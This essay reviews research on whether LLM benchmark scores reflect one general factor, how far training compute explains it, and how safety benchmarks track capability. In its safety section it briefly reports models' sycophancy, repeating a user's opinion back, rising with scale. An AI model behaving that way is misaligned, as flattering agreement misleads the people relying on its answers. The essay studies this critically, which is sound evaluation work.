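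Sha and Zhao's effective dimensionality of 1.66 is very weak evidence about whether there are one or five smaller abilities. The measure squares each component's share of the variance, so once one component is large, the small ones barely affect the result. With six benchmarks and a first component that explains 75.6% of the variance, the effective dimensionality has to be between 1.58 and 1.71, however the other components divide the remaining 24.4%. Sha and Zhao therefore go too far when they conclude that only 28% of the reported scores carry independent information and that the equivalent of 4.3 benchmarks is redundant. Elsewhere they themselves describe the measure as a screening tool and not a count of abilities.

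### Why studies find different numbers of factors

The ADeLe Team lists three conflicting results: Burnell and colleagues' three factors, a single factor in an early paper by Ilić, and two components in an Epoch AI essay. It attributes the conflict to changing sets of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. The team is promoting its own method, which defines 18 abilities in advance instead of inferring them from correlations, but its criticism is sound.

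A factor can appear only if several tests share something the others lack. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of language modelling and found a language modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so they couldn't have found one.

Splitting a benchmark into smaller parts can also change its measured dimensionality. Sha and Zhao found an effective dimensionality of 1.1 across MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects and 6.8 across its individual questions, although noise in right-or-wrong answers to single questions raises the second figure. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the question-level figure was 29, but only eight components were larger than chance would produce, and only two or three could be reproduced when they split the set of models in half.

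The choice of models matters just as much. As the ADeLe Team notes, an ability that all the models share, or that all of them lack, cannot appear as a factor, because the models do not differ in it. The choice of models can even change the sign of a correlation. Across the full leaderboard, scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, correlated at about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, but in a selection of 188 mostly well-known models the correlation was −0.64.

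Sha and Zhao attribute this reversal mainly to model size, but the reversal remained after they removed the effect of size, with a correlation of 0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the smaller one. The way developers trained the well-known models, or the way those models were selected, seems a more likely explanation.

Missing scores cause a different problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Principal component analysis needs a complete table. The complete block the paper found with 13 benchmarks covered only six models, and one component accounted for 89.6% of the variation in their scores. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so a block that small could not reveal many abilities even if they existed.

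They also tried a method that works when scores are missing. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them with different numbers of factors, and got the smallest error with two. This shows how many factors help with prediction, which is not what parallel analysis tests. A third factor might be real but too hard to estimate from such a sparse table.

Finally, two different descriptions of the same correlations can both be correct. Suppose two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8, two reading tests also correlate at 0.8, and each mathematics test correlates at 0.5 with each reading test. Principal component analysis would give a general component with 70% of the variation and a smaller one, with 20%, that contrasts mathematics with reading. A researcher could instead rotate the axes, which means choosing different directions in the same space, and get a mathematics factor and a reading factor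 that correlate at about 0.63.

Burnell and colleagues used this kind of rotation, which allows the factors to correlate. Their 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component must account for at least about 58% of the variation. The three factors they found are therefore compatible with a strong general factor, although Burnell and colleagues present the result as evidence that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic".

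The percentages also need checking against the original papers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor explaining 85% of the variation, but Ilić and Gignac's published paper gives 65.6%.

### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the general factor peaked around 2023 and has since weakened as developers began to specialise. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation in those 19 models' scores.

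He then divided the models by release date. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences in how developers built their models. He argues that each period is too short for steady improvement over time to explain it.

But each of these groups contains only seven models. On a set of four benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 between the same two periods. With seven models, the standard 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.05 to 0.96, which includes 0.90. The paper's most dramatic figure, 64% for models released after September 2024, comes from four models on four benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges that this sample is too small to confirm a second factor, and parallel analysis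 did not support one in any of the groups he could test.

The fall could also happen without any specialisation. Suppose every score has a general part with a variance of 9 and a part specific to the benchmark with a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and with five of them the first component accounts for 92% of the variation. Now suppose a later group of models is closer together in general ability, and the variance of the general part is only 2.5. The correlations fall to 0.71 and the first component's share to 77%, although the specific parts vary as much as before. These variances are invented to match Krakauer's percentages, but he would also need to rule out a narrower range of overall ability before attributing the fall to specialisation.

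Newer data do not suggest that the general factor has gone away. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a table in May 2026 that includes 51 reasoning models, the kind that Krakauer connects with the decline. In their complete blocks of scores, the first component still accounted for 78–90% of the variation, though some blocks were as small as Krakauer's groups.

### What could produce a dominant factor

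Krakauer distinguishes a general factor, which summarizes the correlations between benchmark scores, from a general ability inside the models, which would cause them. For another possible explanation, he points to a century-old argument in psychology by Godfrey Thomson, who proposed that tests correlate because each one draws on many small abilities and these sets overlap.

A single factor can explain most of the variation in benchmark scores even when no single general ability exists. If there were 100 unrelated skills that all mattered equally, and each benchmark used a random 80 of them, any two benchmarks would share about 64 skills and correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. With ten such benchmarks, the first component would account for about 82% of the variation, more than in the study of 156 models.

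The factor could also arise because developers train their models on overlapping web text and all try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks, or because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share among his 19 models fell from 90% to 77%, so one factor still dominated. These figures don't show how much of that factor comes from training compute.

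Even when one factor dominates, the rest of the variation can be more than noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores hidden from their method better with two factors than with one, and a second factor that captured only random noise would not have helped. Their smaller factor had long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and competition mathematics and web search tasks at the other. The models that scored highest on this factor were not generally the strongest.

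These differences can matter a lot when choosing a model. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the model with the best average across the six benchmarks ranked 441st on MATH. Someone who used the average to choose a model for mathematics would have overlooked hundreds that scored higher on MATH.

### Predicting one score from others

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the two factors to build BenchPress, a tool that predicts a model's missing scores from the ones it already has. To test it, they hid half of a model's known scores and predicted them from the other half, with a median error of 4.6 points. They also found five benchmarks from which they could predict scores on the other benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 points: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and the first version of ARC-AGI.

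This tool could save developers a lot of money when they need only a rough estimate of a model's score. It is less useful for close comparisons, because half of the predictions in the main test were off by more than 4.6 points. It could not reliably separate two models three points apart. The public scores it relies on also come from different prompts, reasoning budgets and test software, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

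A predictable benchmark is still worth running, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not claim otherwise, despite their title. A predicted score is roughly what a model would get if it followed the same pattern as earlier models, and running the benchmark shows whether it does. If a developer had accidentally trained a model on the answers to one benchmark, BenchPress would still predict an ordinary score, and only the real score would be suspiciously high. The full results also show which problems the model got wrong, which can't be learned from a predicted total.

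The predictions also depend on earlier testing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept a benchmark only if at least eight models had scores on it, so some models have to be tested on a new benchmark before its other results can be predicted. Even if scores on one benchmark predicted scores on another very accurately, the two could measure different things. BBH and MMLU-Pro rank today's models almost identically, but training a model heavily on logic puzzles might raise its BBH score without changing its knowledge of chemistry.

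## How far training compute explains the common factor

Training compute is an obvious candidate for the cause of the general factor, because scores on most benchmarks rise with it.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

If training compute is the only thing two scores share, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with log compute. For example, if a spelling test and a planning test each correlate at 0.9 with log compute, they correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for 83% of the variation, even though no two tests measured the same ability.

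The correlation between two tests depends heavily on how widely the models in the panel differ in compute. In the example, compute accounts for 0.81 of each score's variance and everything else accounts for 0.19. If the panel includes only models from the middle of the range, so that the spread of log compute is a third of what it was, the variance due to compute shrinks by a factor of nine, to 0.09, but the other 0.19 stays the same. For the same tests, the correlation then falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.19), or about 0.32, and the share of variance explained by the first component of ten such tests falls to 39%.

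Real panels easily span a wide enough range of training compute for this to matter. In the 809-model panel from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. A third of that range on a log scale is only an 11-fold difference. Epoch AI's pairwise correlations are probably high partly because its models span a similarly wide range.

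The same arithmetic gives a rough test of whether compute could be the whole explanation. If it were, two benchmarks that correlate at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's study, would each share about 73% of their variance with log compute, and the general factor would be almost the same thing as log compute. But parameter count accounted for well under half of the variation in the study's general factor. Parameter count is a rough substitute for compute, so this doesn't settle the matter, but compute would have to account for much more of the variation than parameter count does.

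### Taking out model size

Kearns tested the idea more directly, using the scores of 4,395 models from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BBH. These are difficult reasoning tasks that range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between two subtasks was 0.64. He then fitted an S-shaped curve for each subtask that predicted its score from the logarithm of parameter count. When he correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

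That drop understates the effect of size, because controlling for size also reduces the variance of each score. The two averages imply that size explains roughly 31% of the variance in a typical subtask. Size therefore accounts for about 0.31 of the original correlation of 0.64, or nearly half. These figures are approximate because the formula behind them is for ordinary correlations, and Kearns used rank correlations. The average also hides large differences between subtasks. Size explained 52% of the variation on a task about humorous misspellings of names, but only 12% on one about working out who is lying.

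Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is itself a stand-in for model size. When he fitted an ordinary factor model to the raw scores, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared, and a fit to log parameter count explained 47% of the variation in that factor's values (R² = 0.47). He then fitted a model in which size influences the factors directly. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

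However, Kearns's second model added a logit transformation of the scores as well as size. The transformation stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale, so that an S-shaped rise becomes a straight line. When he fitted a version with the transformation but without size, its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Almost all of the change in structure therefore came from the transformation rather than from adding size.

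The general factor also probably did not go away. Kearns allowed his factors to correlate, and the three largest all rise with parameter count. As with the mathematics and reading factors in the previous section, several correlated factors can describe the same data as one strong general factor. Size also explains less than half of the variation in the original factor (R² = 0.47), which is low if that factor is supposed to be a stand-in for size.

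Other statistics in the study don't support the claim either. The version of the model that included size did better on two measures that balance fit against complexity, but worse on the ordinary measures of fit. Size helps predict scores, so a model that includes it should do better on some criteria whether or not a general ability exists.

Kearns also predicted scores on held-out subtasks. He fitted each method to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and tested it on the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for one based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask on tracking events in time. The reported p-value matches a test that treats the two lists of errors as unrelated. Comparing the errors subtask by subtask is more sensitive and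 gives a p-value of about 0.18.

Scores on other subtasks predicted the score on a new subtask much better than parameter count alone did, so the subtasks share something that parameter count doesn't capture. Part of that could be training compute, because Kearns controlled for parameter count but not for the number of training tokens. His control treats two 70-billion-parameter Llama models as identical even though one used eight times as much training compute as the other.

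### Differences between model families

An earlier study suggests one reason why compute predicts scores imperfectly across a mixed panel. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) calculated principal components from seven benchmarks and 77 models. As Kearns reports, the first component accounted for about 80% of the variation. They then modelled a model's position on each component as

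capability ≈ family slope × log(training compute) + family offset

All models in a family, such as Llama 3.1, share a slope and an offset, which can differ between families. Suppose two families both gain one unit for each tenfold increase in compute, but one has an offset 0.5 higher. That family reaches any given level with about a third of the compute the other needs. Even if each family followed its own line perfectly, a chart of both would show the models scattered around a single line.

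Benchmark components also predicted performance on other tasks better than compute or parameter count did. This makes sense if the components reflect how efficiently a developer used its compute as well as how much it used.

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure these influences separately. They predicted MMLU-Pro scores from each model's log training compute, release period and developer, using non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then divided the explained variation among the three predictors with a Shapley decomposition, which averages how much each predictor adds across all the orders in which they can be included.

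Training compute explained 32% of the variation in the common factor. All three predictors together explained 53%, and the other 47% came from differences between individual models. Since compute is one of the three, a linear fit on log compute alone could not have explained more than 53%. Among 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45%.

The overall figure is low partly because the leaderboard contains many fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The researchers found training data sizes for 211 base models, and 770 leaderboard entries are based on these models. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model have almost the same training compute, so compute can't explain why one scores higher than the other.

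The study's abstract attributes 80–90% of performance differences "at the frontier" to training compute, but this figure measures something different from the 32%. Mertens and colleagues took the best model from the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, GPT-4.5, and calculated how much of each model's total fitted score came from compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. Because each share describes a single model's score, it doesn't measure how closely compute tracks the differences among a group of leading models.

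Compute looks dominant in this comparison because GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much of it as Llama 2 70B, a difference of 3.7 orders of magnitude. In the fitted equation, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, so the extra compute adds 2.9. The actual gain was 2.5, because other influences partly cancelled out. If two models come from the same company and period and one used ten times the compute of the other, its expected advantage is 0.79. The smaller model can easily score higher, because efficiency also varies. Among major developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from their compute as models at the 10th percentile would from 41 times as much, a difference worth about 1.3 in log-odds.

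The frontier figure is also uncertain, partly because GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without models whose compute figures came from that source, and scale still contributed the most. But when they estimated the effect of compute separately for larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, 3.7 orders of magnitude would add 1.7, about two-thirds of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. This estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 61 models.

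The study's measure of efficiency may also include preparation for the test. A company that trains on many multiple-choice science questions will get a higher MMLU-Pro score for its compute, and this will be measured as efficiency. Test preparation may also have affected the results on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH. The 90th percentile of efficiency on those problems was 186 times the 10th, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

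### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Capability can rise without an increase in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in the same year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places both models on a common scale. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumes that each model has a single capability number and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the slope controls how quickly scores change as capability rises above or falls below that point. The method doesn't use training compute, so it can't build in a relation between compute and capability.

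GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a capability score of 2.65, and GPT-4.5 had a score of 2.09. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.37 and a slope of 4, they would get about 75% and 25%. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 a year, so the gap of 0.56 is about a year of progress.

If the general factor measured only training compute, GPT-4.5 should have scored higher than GPT-5. But one pair barely affects a correlation across 179 models, and both compute figures are third-party estimates. GPT-5 also reasoned at length before answering, which takes computation that the training figure leaves out. The case therefore shows that capability can rise without more training compute, but not how much of the rise came from better training and how much from extra computation at answer time.

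### One ability or many

Even a perfect correlation with compute would not show whether compute improves one general ability or many separate ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay by Burnham, describes both possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them.

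Training can make an AI system good at one task or at many. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Burnham's own evidence is a principal component analysis of Epoch AI's benchmark data, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, less than in most of the studies in the previous section. It looks like a general factor, since all the main weights listed in the essay are positive, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

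The second component was borderline when compared with random data, but it had a recognisable pattern. The benchmarks with large positive weights test agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks such as operating a computer or doing office work. Those with large negative weights test vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. Burnham therefore called the component "Claudiness".

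He takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, as they might have been if a single ability drove everything. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their residuals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. They also call this weak evidence.

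Burnham's result is not entirely independent evidence either, since both analyses used Epoch AI's data. He also filled in each missing score with the average score of the five most similar models. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so this step could strengthen a pattern that sets the family apart.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table gives some further support. Four of the five models with the highest values on its second factor are versions of Claude, and competition mathematics is again at the opposite end. But agentic search is at that end too, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 is not among the top five. More than three-quarters of the scores behind this factor are estimates from a method that assumes there are only two factors. Some developers' models do seem to be relatively better at certain tasks, but the exact shape of the second factor depends on the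 data.

These results rule out the most extreme version of the deep world, in which every difference between models is either general ability or noise. They are much weaker evidence against a milder version, in which one ability explains most of the differences and specialised training explains a few more. A first component that accounts for half or more of the variation fits the milder version well, but it also fits a world of many separate abilities in which the richest developers improve all of them at once.

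### Practising for the test

Burnham's contingent world assumes that developers build real abilities one at a time. A less flattering possibility is that they train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from cheating because the model never sees the test questions. For example, a developer might include many school mathematics problems with worked answers in the training data, which would improve its model's score on any test made of such problems.

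If the best-funded developers train their models on the tasks in every well-known benchmark, they could produce a general factor with no general ability behind it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed adjusting for this by giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. They found that with this adjustment, most reported cases of abilities emerging suddenly at a certain scale largely vanish.

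In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, for five passes through the data, then scored it on that benchmark's test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

Rankings on different benchmarks agreed much better afterwards. Average Kendall's tau, which compares how many pairs of models two benchmarks put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component explained 86% of the variation, up from 70%, and among Qwen models alone it explained 93%, up from 74%. Models' scores on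 this component rise with pretraining compute.

Removing the differences in practice strengthened the general factor, when it should have weakened it if unequal practice had created the factor. Uneven practice seems to act mostly as noise specific to each benchmark. In the arithmetic at the start of this section, removing half of that noise would raise the correlation between two tests from 0.81 to about 0.90.

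Uneven practice may also explain some of the smaller factors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the second component fell from 13% to 7% after the fine-tuning, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite this line of work as a possible explanation for their own second factor. A model family that does unusually well on coding tests may have trained more on similar tasks, in which case "Claudiness" would partly reflect training data.

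However, this result is limited by the panel's wide range of models, which run from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to Qwen models with 14 billion and span about four orders of magnitude in training compute. Across such a wide range, a shared dependence on compute will produce a dominant component by itself, and removing other differences will make it more dominant. The Qwen models alone range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment with models of similar training compute would show how much of the 86% depends on the range. Most of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and the researchers dropped some on which fine-tuning failed to help many of the models.

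Distinct abilities may persist after equal practice. Before fine-tuning, the agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks was 0.55, no higher than their agreement with benchmarks in most other categories. After fine-tuning, it was 0.84, compared with 0.66–0.77 for their agreement with other categories. Equal practice therefore made the two tests look more like measures of mathematics. This is only one pair of benchmarks, but it is some evidence against the claim that only a single factor remains.

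The method also depends on having suitable training questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that MMLU's training questions are largely reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge. When they fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, its score on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

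They used reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for good answers. Each model first trained on one problem with a known answer. It then trained on the test questions without their answers, and was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had beaten the base model by an average of 27 points, but this gap almost vanished after the extra training.

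Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. Familiarity does not explain every gain, because the models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept their lead. But several of the fine-tuned versions had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. If the base model catches up after similar training, that could mean that it could reason all along or that it learned quickly. Either way, a modest amount of additional training moved scores by far more than its compute would suggest.

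### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict that benchmark scores will correlate and that they will rise with compute, so more correlations of the same kind won't help much. They differ in what they predict about less usual observations:

| Observation | One underlying ability | Many abilities improved at once | Practice on test-like tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer adds training in one area, such as coding | Scores rise in unrelated areas too | Scores rise mainly in that area | Scores rise mainly on tests that resemble the new training |
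| Models take a test unlike anything in their training | Scores follow the general factor | Scores follow it weakly | Scores follow it weakly |
| All models get equal practice before each test | The general factor stays or gets stronger | Differences between areas remain | The general factor gets weaker |

Of these, equal practice has the most evidence so far. The results count against practice as the main source of the general factor, at least among open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They don't show whether the factor comes from one ability or many, because pretraining on web text could improve many abilities together. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking base models by how well they predicted new text before fine-tuning agreed closely with their benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78, but predicting text well could draw on one ability or on hundreds.

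Comparing models with nearly equal training compute would separately test how much the range of compute contributes to the correlations. If the correlations fall close to zero, compute was producing most of them. If they stay high, some other difference between the models, such as the quality of their training data, must be affecting scores across benchmarks. Sha and Zhao's comparison of BBH and MMLU-Pro within groups of similarly sized models comes close to this check, and the two benchmarks still agreed. But models of similar size can still differ a lot in training tokens, and therefore in compute, and two benchmarks are too few to represent the rest.

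Epoch AI proposes the unusual test in the second row of the table and explains why it is hard to run. Few people outside a company know what its models were trained on, so outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so anyone looking for tests that break the general pattern will tend to find some.

Adding training in one area while keeping everything else the same would give the most direct evidence. The Claude models come closest to this in public data, but nobody outside Anthropic can compare them with versions that lacked the extra coding training.

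## Safety benchmarks that follow capability and compute

A safety benchmark is a test whose score people treat as a measure of how safely a model behaves, for example how honest or unbiased it is. If the scores rise with general capability, a developer can train a larger model and report the higher scores as progress on safety without having worked on safety. Critics call this safetywashing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how many benchmarks allow it. The models they tested are weak by current standards, but much of the later work on the question starts from this study.

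### Calculating the correlations

The method has four steps:

1. Test 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and BBH, and rescale the scores on each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the first principal component and use each model's position on it as a general capability score. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and the scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.
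3. Test the same models on a safety benchmark, turn the scale so that higher means safer, and calculate Spearman's correlation with the general capability score.
4. Do the same with training compute, for the 21 models whose compute was public or possible to estimate from parameters and tokens.

The paper prints correlations as percentages, so its 82% appears here as 0.82.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
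|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that another model rates highly | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.67 |
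| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Does not fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 | −0.18 |

Ren and colleagues compared these figures with the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, which was 0.675. They argued that a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is not very distinct from general capability, and they counted anything below 0.40 as low. From this they concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and compute.

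The 0.675 describes pairs of single benchmarks, so it is not quite the right comparison for the table, which compares each safety benchmark with a less noisy composite of 12 capability benchmarks. Those 12 benchmarks correlate with the composite at 0.83 on average, from 0.62 for MATH to 0.90 for the medical test MedQA. (These figures are slightly too high, because each benchmark is part of the composite.) ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench still look like ordinary capability benchmarks by this standard. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes and which the paper also treats as closely tied to capability, has a correlation of 0.62. This is no higher than the figure for MATH, and few people would say that MATH measures only general capability.

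The two columns also count as little more than one piece of evidence, because anything that correlates with either compute or the general capability score will nearly always correlate with the other. Among base models, which have had only pretraining, the correlation between compute and the capability score was 0.965.

The 0.40 cutoff is also imprecise. With 26 models, the standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 runs from about 0.02 to 0.68, so a benchmark at the cutoff could be almost unrelated to capability or as closely related to it as capability tests typically are to each other. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the 26 models belong to the Qwen1.5 family. The models also range from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and a range that wide raises correlations, as in the previous section.

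### Strong negative correlations

Ren and colleagues describe the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low, but a correlation of −0.67 is as strong as one of 0.67. A developer can't raise a sycophancy score just by training a larger model, so the benchmark is hard to use for safetywashing. But a strong correlation of either sign raises the same doubt about whether the score measures something separate from capability.

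The clearest case is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its safety score rises as accuracy falls, and it correlates with general capability at −0.89. Accuracy on WMDP therefore correlates with capability at 0.89, about as closely as MedQA does. Across these models WMDP behaves like a knowledge test, although it can still be good for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model.

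WMDP also shows how greater capability can by definition mean less safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people might reasonably judge less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

Capability may also explain part of the sycophancy result. To agree with a user, a model has to infer the user's view, which very small models may fail to do. If so, some of the rise in sycophancy with scale comes from larger models inferring that view better rather than from a stronger tendency to please.

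### Knowing what is right and doing it

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both meant to test machine ethics, but the correlation with capability is 0.82 for ETHICS and −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because ETHICS tests knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities. A model can correctly label an action as wrong and still take it. Models learn about morality from the same text as they learn about chemistry, so it is not surprising that pretraining improves their moral knowledge.

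They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, and results in their appendix support this warning. The part of ETHICS about duties and exemptions tests knowledge like the rest, but its correlation with capability is only 0.39, which counts as low. HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, has a correlation of 0.89 on dialogues and 0.18 on question answering.

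The scoring rule can also greatly change a benchmark's correlation with capability. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, a score for truthfulness alone correlated with capability at 0.33, while a score that also required the answer to be informative correlated at 0.73. A model can earn the first score by replying "I have no comment", but it needs some knowledge to earn the second. Someone who reported only one of these scores could make TruthfulQA look either weakly or strongly related to capability.

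BBQ, a test of social bias, gives the clearest comparison because its two halves are so similar. An ambiguous question might describe an old man and a young man and ask which one is bad with computers, when the right answer is that the text doesn't say. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so the model only has to read it. Scores on this second half correlate with capability at 0.77, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous half. BBQ's designers included the second half as a control, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

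Comparing a safety test with an ordinary version of the same test is more informative than comparing it with an average correlation of 0.675. AdvGLUE is meant to test robustness. It takes questions from GLUE, an older set of language tasks, and adds typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to cause errors. AdvGLUE correlated with capability at 0.66 and the original questions at 0.62, so the changes did not lower the correlation.

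Ren and colleagues say that their findings are much the same for base models, which is true of most of the high correlations but not of several weaker ones. On the ambiguous half of BBQ, the correlation is 0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models. On CrowS-Pairs, another bias test, it is −0.32 for base models and 0.29 for chat models. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, has a strong negative correlation with capability among base models and a weak one among chat models. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so the more capable ones are probably just better at following the prompt. Training after pretraining can therefore change how a safety score relates to compute, even though it adds very little compute.

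### Calibration

Calibration shows how capability can affect a safety score, because the mathematics is simple. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, and likewise at other confidence levels. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the actual outcomes, where lower is better.

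Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and let p be the share of them that are right. Each right answer contributes (1 − c)² and each wrong one c², so the average is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second, called the refinement term, is small when the model is nearly always right and does not depend on whether the confidence was justified. Averaging both terms over all levels of confidence gives the full Brier score.

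Here are two invented models, each of which always reports the same confidence:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reported | 60% | 99% |
| Answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Squared calibration error | 0 | 0.008 |
| Refinement term | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.098 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, but B has by far the better Brier score because it knows more.

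The same thing happens with real models. On MMLU, Brier scores (reversed so that higher is better) had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across the chat models. For RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the average calibration term alone, the correlation was 0.201. On ImageNet, a set of photographs for testing vision models, the correlations were 0.985 for Brier scores and 0.152 for RMS calibration error.

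The formula explains this fully only for models that are right more than half the time, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and falls again below that. Ren and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that covers the probabilities of all the answer options, which avoids this problem. On a four-option test, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.188. A perfectly calibrated model with 60% on its first choice and the rest spread evenly scores 0.147.

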